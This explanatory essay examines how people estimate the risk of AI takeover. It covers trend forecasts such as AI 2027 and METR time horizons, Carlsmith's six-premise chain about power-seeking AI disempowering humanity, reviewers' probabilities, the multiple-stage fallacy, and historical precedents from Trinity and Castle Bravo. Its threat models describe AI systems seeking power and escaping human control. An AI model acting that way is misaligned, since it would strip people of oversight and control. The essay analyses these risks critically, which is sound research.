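Some forecasters start from a trend instead of a frequency. In his essay on existential risk estimates, titotal shows how this can fail even with plenty of data. Researchers had catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that deadlier attacks become rarer in a regular way. titotal extends this trend to an attack that kills everyone on Earth and gets a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, but he advises against taking the result seriously. The data cover about a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the extension assumes that the pattern holds for another ten-millionfold. If the trend bent slightly downward, the estimate would be at least a thousand times smaller. A similar count of deaths from AI would be even less helpful, because there have been too few to establish a trend, and they involve today's systems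 instead of the future ones that people fear.

Forecasts of AI therefore usually extend a trend in what computers can do. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy from 1900 onwards, through five kinds of hardware from electromechanical calculators to computer chips. The number grew at least exponentially for a century, even as the hardware changed. He extended the curve to the point where $1,000 would buy as much calculation as a human brain performs, and then to 2045. He expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote.

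Kurzweil's chart tracks the price of calculation, so it can forecast intelligence only if we know how much calculation intelligence takes. Participants in Vinge's 1992 workshop disagreed about that by a factor of ten million. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a more careful estimate of this kind. She used the brain as a reference point to estimate how much computation it might take to train a transformative AI system, then projected when somebody could afford it, given trends in hardware prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such estimates assume both that AI needs about as much computation as the brain and that we know how much the brain uses. They add that these estimates don't address whether people would lose control of the resulting AI.

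### The AI 2027 timeline model

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, tells a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and then either kills everyone or doesn't, depending on what governments do. None of its authors thought 2027 was the median date, but they argued that it was plausible and published a computer model to support the claim. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a blogger who works as a computational physicist, criticizes the model in detail and explains how it works more clearly than the original does.

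The simpler version of the model uses a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR times people on a set of software and research tasks, then tests AI systems on them. A system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a person an hour. In the model's central estimates, the horizon is 15 minutes in 2025 and its first doubling takes 4.5 months. The forecasters then estimate when the horizon will be long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of the two main forecasters put the required horizon at a month and a half, and the other, Eli Lifland, put it at ten years.

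They gave about a 40% chance that the horizon would keep doubling at a steady rate, before any help from AI research assistants, and about 40% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Under the second assumption, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take only 45 months in total (4.5 ÷ 0.1).

| Months from the start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
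|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| 18 | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| 27 | 16 hours | 104 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

The 45 months don't depend on the starting point. A Reddit user changed the initial 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder. titotal accepts that such a curve might be a fair approximation for a short period, but he finds little reason to prefer it to any other curve that bends upwards. One argument for the curve was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that, if anything, this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

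The model then speeds up both curves, on the grounds that AI will help with AI research. titotal ran this part of the model backwards and found it implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools were speeding up the relevant research by only 3% to 30%. The forecasters had also publicized a graph that didn't come from their model, as Lifland confirmed.

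The most damaging criticism, which applies to more than this one model, is that curves that fit the data about equally well can give very different forecasts. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted them with a version of the shortening-doublings curve and with another accelerating curve of his own. The two were almost indistinguishable over the period covered by the data, but by 2030 the first reaches an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, without endorsing any of them. Their predictions for when a superhuman coder would arrive ranged from less than a year away to never.

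Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid him $500 for the errors he had found and continued to defend their conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They called their forecast "(unfortunately)" the best in the world and invited others to improve on it. Lifland's revised model gave median dates of 2029 and 2030. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* expresses gratitude for the substance of titotal's article but argues that in several places he demands too close a match with past data. That may be right about some details, but a forecaster who departs from the data needs another reason to choose a curve, and the original write-up gave only thin reasons.

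### Whether fast growth can last

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the growth of the world's population and found that it would become infinite in 2026. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) uses their forecast as a warning in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Population growth had been accelerating, but it later slowed, and the United Nations expects the population to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad thinks the idea of an intelligence explosion invites the same mistake, because it requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are many times more intelligent than people. He considers this a very strong claim that needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect a slowdown.

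Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort as at the start. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from the people working on them.

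A process can't run faster than its slowest part allows. If AI made nine-tenths of the work of improving AI instantaneous but couldn't speed up the rest, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Some of the slow parts are physical, such as mining materials, building factories and generating power. Transistors are also already only about ten times as wide as an atom, which limits how much smaller they can get.

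Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess ratings, Go ratings and weather prediction. Chips have about 33 million times as many transistors as they did fifty years ago, but few people would say computers are 33 million times as intelligent.

This last argument is weaker than the others because it depends on the scale used. In the standard chess rating system, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad also challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of ability that had grown exponentially. METR has since offered one, its time horizons, although people can dispute whether they measure intelligence.

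His other reasons are good grounds for doubting that growth would continue through many rounds of self-improvement, but they do less to show when it would stop. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to this kind of criticism, concedes that the most extreme scenarios are very unlikely, but argues that AI could still improve itself enough to matter for safety within a short time. Thorstad recognizes that some arguments for existential risk don't need an intelligence explosion. He thinks these arguments need more support, because slower progress gives people time to react and less powerful machines would be less able to destroy humanity.

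### How the trend forecasts have turned out

*AI 2027* made enough definite predictions for anyone to check its accuracy. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025 and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the forecast pace. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace.

The individual predictions had mixed results. They expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They expected OpenAI's yearly revenue to reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. They overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, and they expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the real lead was at most two months. They graded their own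 predictions, and the summary figure depends on how they averaged the results. The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75%, but they trusted this less because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power.

Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run in which the original model reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. Such a close match is impressive for a model with so many faults, and the growth was much faster than the seven-month doubling that METR had found for 2019 to 2025. But after nine months, the time horizons predicted by the curve that reaches infinity and by steady doubling differ by only five minutes, so good results in the first year can't show which is right.

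Other trend forecasts have done respectably too. In 2021, Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed, though Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, also worked on *AI 2027*. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026) examines a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It finds three of the essay's main predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four that nobody can grade yet.

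Cotra's brain-based estimate was too cautious. In a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Alexander says Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they really improved by about 200%. Over five years, the first rate makes algorithms about 4 times as efficient and the second about 240 times. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about an image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easiest improvements. Alexander concludes that an elaborate model can depend on one or two guesses.

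### From capability to takeover

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to forecasts like these. They think people can usefully predict how AI will score on a test or affect the economy, because such events happen often enough for forecasters to build a record. They do warn about how forecasting questions define their terms. When they wrote in 2024, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by results in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate but thought it meant little for policy.

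Even a fully accurate forecast of AI capability doesn't settle the chance of takeover. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which humanity dies and one in which it survives. Both follow from the same progress up to 2027, so grading the forecasts of revenue and test scores can't show which ending is more likely. Another reader of the grading post noted that nobody can yet grade the scenario's claims about whether AI systems share their makers' aims the way they can grade a test score.

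Suppose a forecaster with an excellent record puts the chance of superintelligence by 2040 at 90%. The chance of a takeover by a superintelligence built by then is 0.9% if a superintelligence would take over in 1% of cases, and 45% if it would take over in half of them. Trends in computing and test scores can support the 90%, but the forecaster needs another basis for estimating how likely a superintelligence would be to take over.

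## Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps

Some analysts split the question into more than the two steps of building a superintelligence and losing control to it. They divide the path to takeover into premises, estimate each one on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, and multiply. For three premises the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

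The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, but people often forget that the probability of each step must be its probability given the earlier steps. Suppose it rains in some town on 30% of all days, but on 60% of the days that follow a rainy day. The chance of rain on both Monday and Tuesday is 30% × 60%, or 18%. Someone who treated the two days as independent would multiply 30% by 30% and get 9%.

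The physicist Michael Nielsen applied the rule to Vinge's Singularity about a decade before the best-known estimate. *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* divides the Singularity into three steps: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years, these computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves, and the world then changes beyond recognition. Nielsen thought that anyone who went below 10% or above 90% on either of the first two steps was claiming to understand minds better than anybody does, and he allowed 20% to 90% for the third. Multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.2%, and multiplying the highest gives 73%. Narrower ranges for "moderate" people gave roughly 1% to 50%. He concluded that dismissing the Singularity takes real effort to defend.

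One reader objected that Nielsen could have added a step, such as whether the machines would take any interest in the physical world. Nielsen answered that splitting a step in two doesn't change the overall probability, because the two new probabilities must multiply to the old one. The reader agreed about the algebra but pointed out that Nielsen's method would give each new step its own range of 20% to 90%, so the two together would range from 4% to 81%. The reader was right. The answer depended on how many steps Nielsen happened to list, because the ranges came from a rule of thumb about what sounds reasonable for a single step.

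### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain comes from Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans. They also model the world well enough to account, in those plans, for what power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

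| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability, given the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
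| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 5.4% in the fifth row is a probability of AI takeover, and the last row adds a judgement about how bad a takeover would be. Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%.

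Carlsmith gives reasons for each figure, some much fuller than others. The 65% for the first premise comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which the report doesn't discuss. He leaves a 20% chance that the second is false because specialized systems might together do the work without any of them planning strategically. He gives the third only 40%, partly because training heavily against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and partly because companies have reasons not to deploy a system they distrust. The fourth and fifth depend on how firms and governments would react to early failures. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he stresses that this is still far from disempowering everyone. He says he hasn't thought much about the sixth.

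Carlsmith presents his probabilities as guesses, so it would be hard to accuse him of passing them off as measurements. He considers them "preferable, relative to leaving things in purely qualitative terms" such as "significant risk", because they communicate his best guesses and make it easier for others to disagree productively. He also says that readers should treat the numbers as very tentative, that the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, and that readers with other forecasts should substitute their own.

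In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he didn't say in it which premises had changed. Raising the two 40% figures to 60% would give 11.6%, but many other adjustments would also bring the total above 10%. The revised figure therefore lacks the main advantage of a chain, which is that readers can see where the total comes from.

### How far small changes move the product

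Taking ten percentage points off each of Carlsmith's six figures lowers the result to about 1.6%. Adding ten points to each, with the last capped at 100%, raises it to about 12.7%. The second result is nearly eight times the first, although few people could explain why the chance of strong incentives should be 80% and not 70%. A ten-point change to the lower figures affects the result most, since ten points is a quarter of 40% but only about a tenth of 95%.

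In Carlsmith's own tests, the total varied even more, from about 1% with low-end values for the premises to about 40% with high-end values. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

Multiplying guesses adds no evidence, but the product can look firmer than the guesses that go into it. A reader who checks that six numbers multiply to 5.1% may feel that they have checked the estimate. Splitting a question into parts does help when the errors in the parts are unrelated, because some of them cancel out. If each of six figures is typically wrong by a factor of 1.25 and the errors are unrelated, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.7. If all six errors are in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 3.8. One person's guesses about AI are likely to err in the same direction, because they all depend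 on the same general outlook.

### The same premises in other hands

Open Philanthropy collected reviews of the report from twelve people, most of whom gave their own probabilities. In 2023 it also paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to ask a group of superforecasters about the premises. The table shows some of these estimates, with the premises in the same order as before.

| Who | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Stated total |
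|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein, philosopher | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| David Wallace, philosopher | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
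| Superforecasters, combined | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Ben Garfinkel, AI governance researcher | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest total, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, was over 77%, so the twelve reviewers' answers differ by a factor of almost four million. That spread makes the totals useless as a measurement, but the figures for each premise show fairly well where the reviewers disagree. The gap between Wallace's 2% and Levinstein's 12% comes almost entirely from the first premise. Both men's figures imply a 17% chance of disempowerment given that people can build APS systems by 2070. Wallace and the anonymous engineer agree on 2% for nearly opposite reasons. The engineer expected APS systems but thought they were unlikely to cause a trillion dollars of damage. Wallace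 doubted that anyone would build them in time, but was almost sure they would cause serious damage if the first three premises held.

Thorstad and Kokotajlo assign nearly the same probabilities to the first and last premises. Most of the difference between their overall estimates comes from the third premise, where Kokotajlo's figure is 750 times Thorstad's, and the fifth, where it is 190 times as high.

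Forecasters' stated totals don't always match the product of the probabilities they give each premise. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, well below his stated 65%, and he told Carlsmith that he was worried about the bias in long chains. The superforecasters' combined figures multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their stated 1%. These needn't match exactly, because combining people's answers to each premise is a different calculation from combining their totals, but a fivefold gap leaves a reader unsure which number to use. Asked a separate question, the same group gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence by 2200 if somebody builds it by 2070. They gave a 40% chance that somebody will build it by then.

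The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower probabilities to the last three. He moved his estimate only somewhat towards theirs. He said this was because their written arguments had mostly not persuaded him and their skill was less proven on long-range questions.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky believes that long chains of steps lead people to underestimate probabilities, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his argument at length. He says that people don't properly imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they judge a later one, overlook other ways to reach the outcome, and tend to give middling probabilities to anything they are asked about. Because of that last habit, a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps. If a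 person gives no step more than 80%, the product is at most about 26% for six steps, 11% for ten and 1% for twenty.

Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver described six "stages of doom" that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to less than 2% overall. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, from the complex systems research institute NECSI, objected that Silver had treated the stages as independent and that every other candidate faced difficulties too. If each of the seventeen candidates had a 1.6% chance, there would be only a 27% chance that any of them won, though somebody had to. Trump won, and Silver admitted the mistake, as reported in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: 'We basically got the Republican race wrong'*.

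The method was flawed regardless of the outcome, although one surprising result can't refute a forecast of 2%. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown that he is stronger than the forecaster thought, so he has a better chance at the fifth. If the six probabilities had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, their product would have been about 13%. A forecaster in August has to imagine how they would judge the later stages after being surprised four times, and Yudkowsky argues that people don't adjust nearly enough when the surprise is only hypothetical.

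Jeff Kaufman replied to Yudkowsky, who had called Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work (whether doctors could one day revive people frozen after death) an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that he had made each step conditional on the earlier ones, and that he knew of no alternative route to revival likely enough to matter. He conceded that it is hard to condition fully, and that his first version had so many categories of "other" failure that together they came to 75%, which illustrates Yudkowsky's complaint. But he thought the method was generally good, because people who guess at a large question directly have little to go on. He pointed out that businesses routinely predict how many customers will complete a purchase by estimating the share who get through each stage, which works much better than guessing the total.

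That defence is sound for businesses because they can estimate each stage from data, as when a shop counts the customers who reach its checkout page. Nobody has such data for most of Carlsmith's premises.

Carlsmith lists much the same three biases himself. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He admits that this proves little, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also replies, fairly, that a short chain can hide conditions that a long one would reveal. Some outcomes require many things to go wrong, and someone who estimates the overall probability directly can forget that.

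### Routes outside the chain

A chain gives the probability of one route, and the probability of the outcome is at least that high. Carlsmith therefore calls his estimates lower bounds, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070. His chain omits cases in which somebody deploys a dangerous system by accident, builds one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, or loses control of a system that lacks one of the three APS properties. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, though he calls the adjustment unprincipled. The total also leaves out people who use AI to seize power for themselves, and disasters in which no AI system seeks power. But if his six guesses are too high, the true figure could be lower than 5%.

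In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland makes the related complaint that the premises present catastrophe as the outcome that takes many steps, which may bias everyone's estimates downwards. One could equally ask what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that took five achievements, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, humanity would have only a 33% chance of succeeding. Soares made a similar complaint, and thought the argument for survival was the one that required many things to be true at once.

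*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing alternative routes to disaster, rather than steps that must all happen, introduces the opposite bias. A pessimist who lists ten separate routes and gives each a modest-sounding 10% will arrive at 65% if the routes are independent, and a longer list would push the figure higher. People who dislike extreme probabilities will therefore get low totals when every item on a list must happen and high totals when any one item would be enough. An analyst who gets 5% from one list and 60% from the other has learned that their opinions are inconsistent, but not which total to keep.

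### Distributions in place of points

Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, uses Carlsmith's chain of steps but argues that giving each step a single probability is misleading. Bates, whose background is in health economics, surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk. He asked them to assume that someone builds artificial general intelligence, and to estimate the probability of each later step towards a catastrophe in which it escapes control. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% probability of such a catastrophe.

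He then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why people have seen no aliens. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, then multiplies the answers together. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about a twentieth were 50% or more. His headline figure was 1.6%.

Low results are common because a high answer in a chain can't offset a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged. Bates concludes that "means are misleading" and that people have overestimated the risk because they expect high and low guesses to cancel out.

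Bates is right that low results are common, but that doesn't support the 1.6% figure. If half the respondents say 10% and half say 90% for each step of a two-step chain, the average answer is 50% for each step, and 50% × 50% is 25%. Picking one answer at random for each step gives 1%, 9%, 9% and 81% equally often. Three of these four results are below 10%, but the ordinary average of all four is still 25%. In any chain where the picks are independent, spreading out the answers around the same average makes low results more common and a few results very high, but doesn't change the ordinary average of the results.

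Bates got his low headline figure by using a different average, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 13% in the two-step example. One reader put the ordinary average of his 5,000 results at 9.65%. (According to another reader, the 18.7% was higher because Bates had averaged the answers to each step geometrically too, which tends to raise an average that is already above 50%.)

The choice of average affects what a person should do. The first reader, who worked for the foundation offering prizes for essays like this one, imagined a gamble that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, where the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary average is 25%, which makes the gamble worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, which would lead a person to turn down a good bet. Bates replied that there are sound reasons to use the geometric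 mean when pooling forecasters' opinions, and some statistical work supports him. But he also describes his results as possible worlds, one of which is ours, and the reader's argument is decisive for results of that kind. If a twentieth of the worlds carry a risk of at least 50%, they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk, so the total can't be 1.6%.

His other difficulty is that the computer draws the answer for each step independently, so it may combine an optimist's answer about one step with a pessimist's about the next and build chains that no respondent believes. The answers of Carlsmith's reviewers suggest how much this could matter, since Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high figures for nearly every step. If each person in the two-step example gives the same answer, 10% or 90%, for both steps, the totals are 1% and 81%, and the ordinary average rises from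 25% to 41%. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and he tried to fix this without fully succeeding. Varying the answers also does not test whether the chain itself is right.

Bates's argument about policy holds despite these objections. An average risk of 10% might mean that everyone agrees on 10%, or that the danger is either slight or enormous and nobody knows which. He compared this to buying a house in a district where one bad electrician did some of the wiring. The buyer faces a 50% chance of fire each year if that electrician wired the house and 1% if he didn't, and should find out who did the work before paying for insurance suited to the average. Bates would therefore spend much more on finding out whether AI is very dangerous or hardly dangerous at all.

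### What a chain can teach

Splitting the estimate into steps adds little to what we know about the size of the risk. The reviewers all worked from the same report and premises, yet their totals ranged from 0.00002% to over 77%. A total can't be more reliable than the guesses behind it, and for the fifth premise in particular there is hardly any evidence to base a guess on.

Splitting the estimate into steps improves the argument more than it improves the number. A person who says only "5%" gives a critic nothing to examine, whereas a critic of Carlsmith can accept five premises and dispute the sixth. Some of the premises can also be checked separately against evidence. Trends in computing and test scores bear on the first, and experiments on whether trained systems seek power bear on the third.

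Thorstad's 0.1% for the third premise shows how this can work. In his review, he asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. Whether or not he is right, other people can examine and answer his reasons, which they couldn't do with the figure 0.00002% alone.

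## How such calculations fared for physical and engineered hazards

No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but astronomers can give a well-founded estimate of how often one will. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the method in their essay for AI as Normal Technology. Observers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and impacts get rarer in a regular way as their energy increases. Suppose that 100 impacts a year exceed some modest energy, and that impacts ten times as energetic are always a tenth as common. Impacts a million times as energetic would then happen about once every 10,000 years. Scientists use data from nuclear weapons tests and some assumptions from physics to work out how large an impact would cause a catastrophe by throwing up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

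titotal's curve for terrorist attacks also ran from many small events to one that nobody has seen, and he advised against trusting it. The asteroid curve deserves more trust because the same physics governs large and small asteroids, and because astronomers can check its upper end. Telescopes find large asteroids long before any of them hits the Earth, and craters on the Moon record earlier impacts. Nobody has a comparable way to count attacks that would kill everyone.

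Narayanan and Kapoor say the method does not carry over to AI, where the unknowns concern technological progress and government. One of their readers added that an asteroid estimate normally leaves out anything people might do to deflect the asteroid, which gives a clear baseline for judging whether a defence is worth building. An AI estimate that left out human activity would include no AI and therefore no risk. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless for AI. That goes too far, since nuclear reactors also exist only because people build them, and engineers estimate a reactor's risk with its operators and safety systems in place. But the reader's point does mean that an estimate for AI is incomplete until its author says which precautions it assumes.

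### The Trinity odds

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to calculate the risk of losing control of a superintelligence before they release it. According to the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he and three students proposed a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. They named it after Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory of the wartime atomic bomb project. The newspaper reports that Compton approved Trinity, the first atomic test, after calculating the odds of a runaway reaction at "slightly less" than one in three million. Tegmark puts the probability of losing control at 90% if somebody builds a superintelligence and relies on the kind of oversight his group studied.

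The fear of a runaway reaction dated from 1942. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* contains a 1991 interview about it with the physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the bomb project's theoretical division. At a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse into carbon and oxygen. The energy released might cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to go and tell Compton. Bethe meanwhile calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react and found the danger "just incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski later did much fuller calculations at Los Alamos.

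Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the work in 1946, a year after the test, in Los Alamos report LA-602. They compared the energy fusion would add to a patch of very hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The losses were greater at every temperature, although at the worst point they were only about 1.6 times the gains. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that reaching such temperatures would take bombs far larger than any then under consideration, and that even with those bombs another physical effect would prevent a chain reaction. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They calculated a safety margin and did not turn it into a probability.

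The figure of one in three million comes from an interview that Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck for a magazine, *The American Weekly*, in 1959, but accounts of it differ. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* describes Buck's figure as a limit that Compton set in advance. The project should go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million, which is nine times one in three million. The Nautilus version seems more likely to be right, since "slightly less" makes more sense as a description of a result just under a limit than of odds for which nobody had set one.

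Neither version identifies who did the calculation. Bethe said that Compton had not seen his calculations or Konopinski's. After a 1975 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* revived the story, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. Bethe's account was not fully reliable, since he told Horgan that Compton had given the interview in 1947 or 1948. But LA-602 contains no such odds, and none of these accounts identifies any other calculation that does. Most likely, Compton was expressing how much risk he would tolerate, or how confident he felt, and Buck or Compton himself later mistook this for the result of a calculation.

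Confidence during the test seems to have depended on how well people knew the physics. Bethe said that he never thought about the atmosphere igniting, and that he was worried about whether the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, would work. James Conant, the president of Harvard, was also watching, and when the flash lasted longer than he expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

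Tegmark has therefore named his constant after a number that probably nobody calculated. Bethe and Konopinski's work is a better precedent for his broader demand that people do the analysis before running the risk. They had a specific mechanism, a theory of how it worked and some measurements, and they showed that the reaction would die out. To follow their example, an AI company would need an argument that its methods of control would hold with a margin of safety, and a percentage can't replace that argument. Tegmark told the Guardian that a figure agreed by several companies would create the "political will" for global safety rules, and it might. But if the companies all relied on the same doubtful assumption, their agreement wouldn't be evidence that the figure was right.

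### When the argument itself is wrong

Bethe's "no chance whatever" was correct about Trinity, but physicists at the same laboratory seriously miscalculated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, says they expected 6 megatons and got 15. They understood the general theory but had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. The fallout caused serious radiation exposure in more than a thousand people and a disputed number of deaths.

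Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use this case to illustrate a general problem. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they really give its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

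Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The second part of the formula is then a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million, and the first part adds only about one in a billion. The total is about a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flawed argument.

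Ord and colleagues based their one in a thousand partly on biomedical journals, where one study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. That is only a loose guide to the reliability of a physics calculation. Many flawed papers escape retraction, but many flaws would also leave a safety report's conclusion unchanged. They acknowledge that the other number, the risk if the argument fails, is even harder to estimate. So the one in a million illustrates how the formula works and is not an estimate of any particular risk.

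Critics of such calculations have a better example from particle physics. Before a collider in Brookhaven, New York, began work, physicists estimated that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of making a kind of matter that might destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth's long survival despite natural collisions of the same kind, but even if such collisions did destroy planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. Nick Bostrom and Tegmark, the physicist who now asks for a Compton constant, pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit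 was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a large risk.

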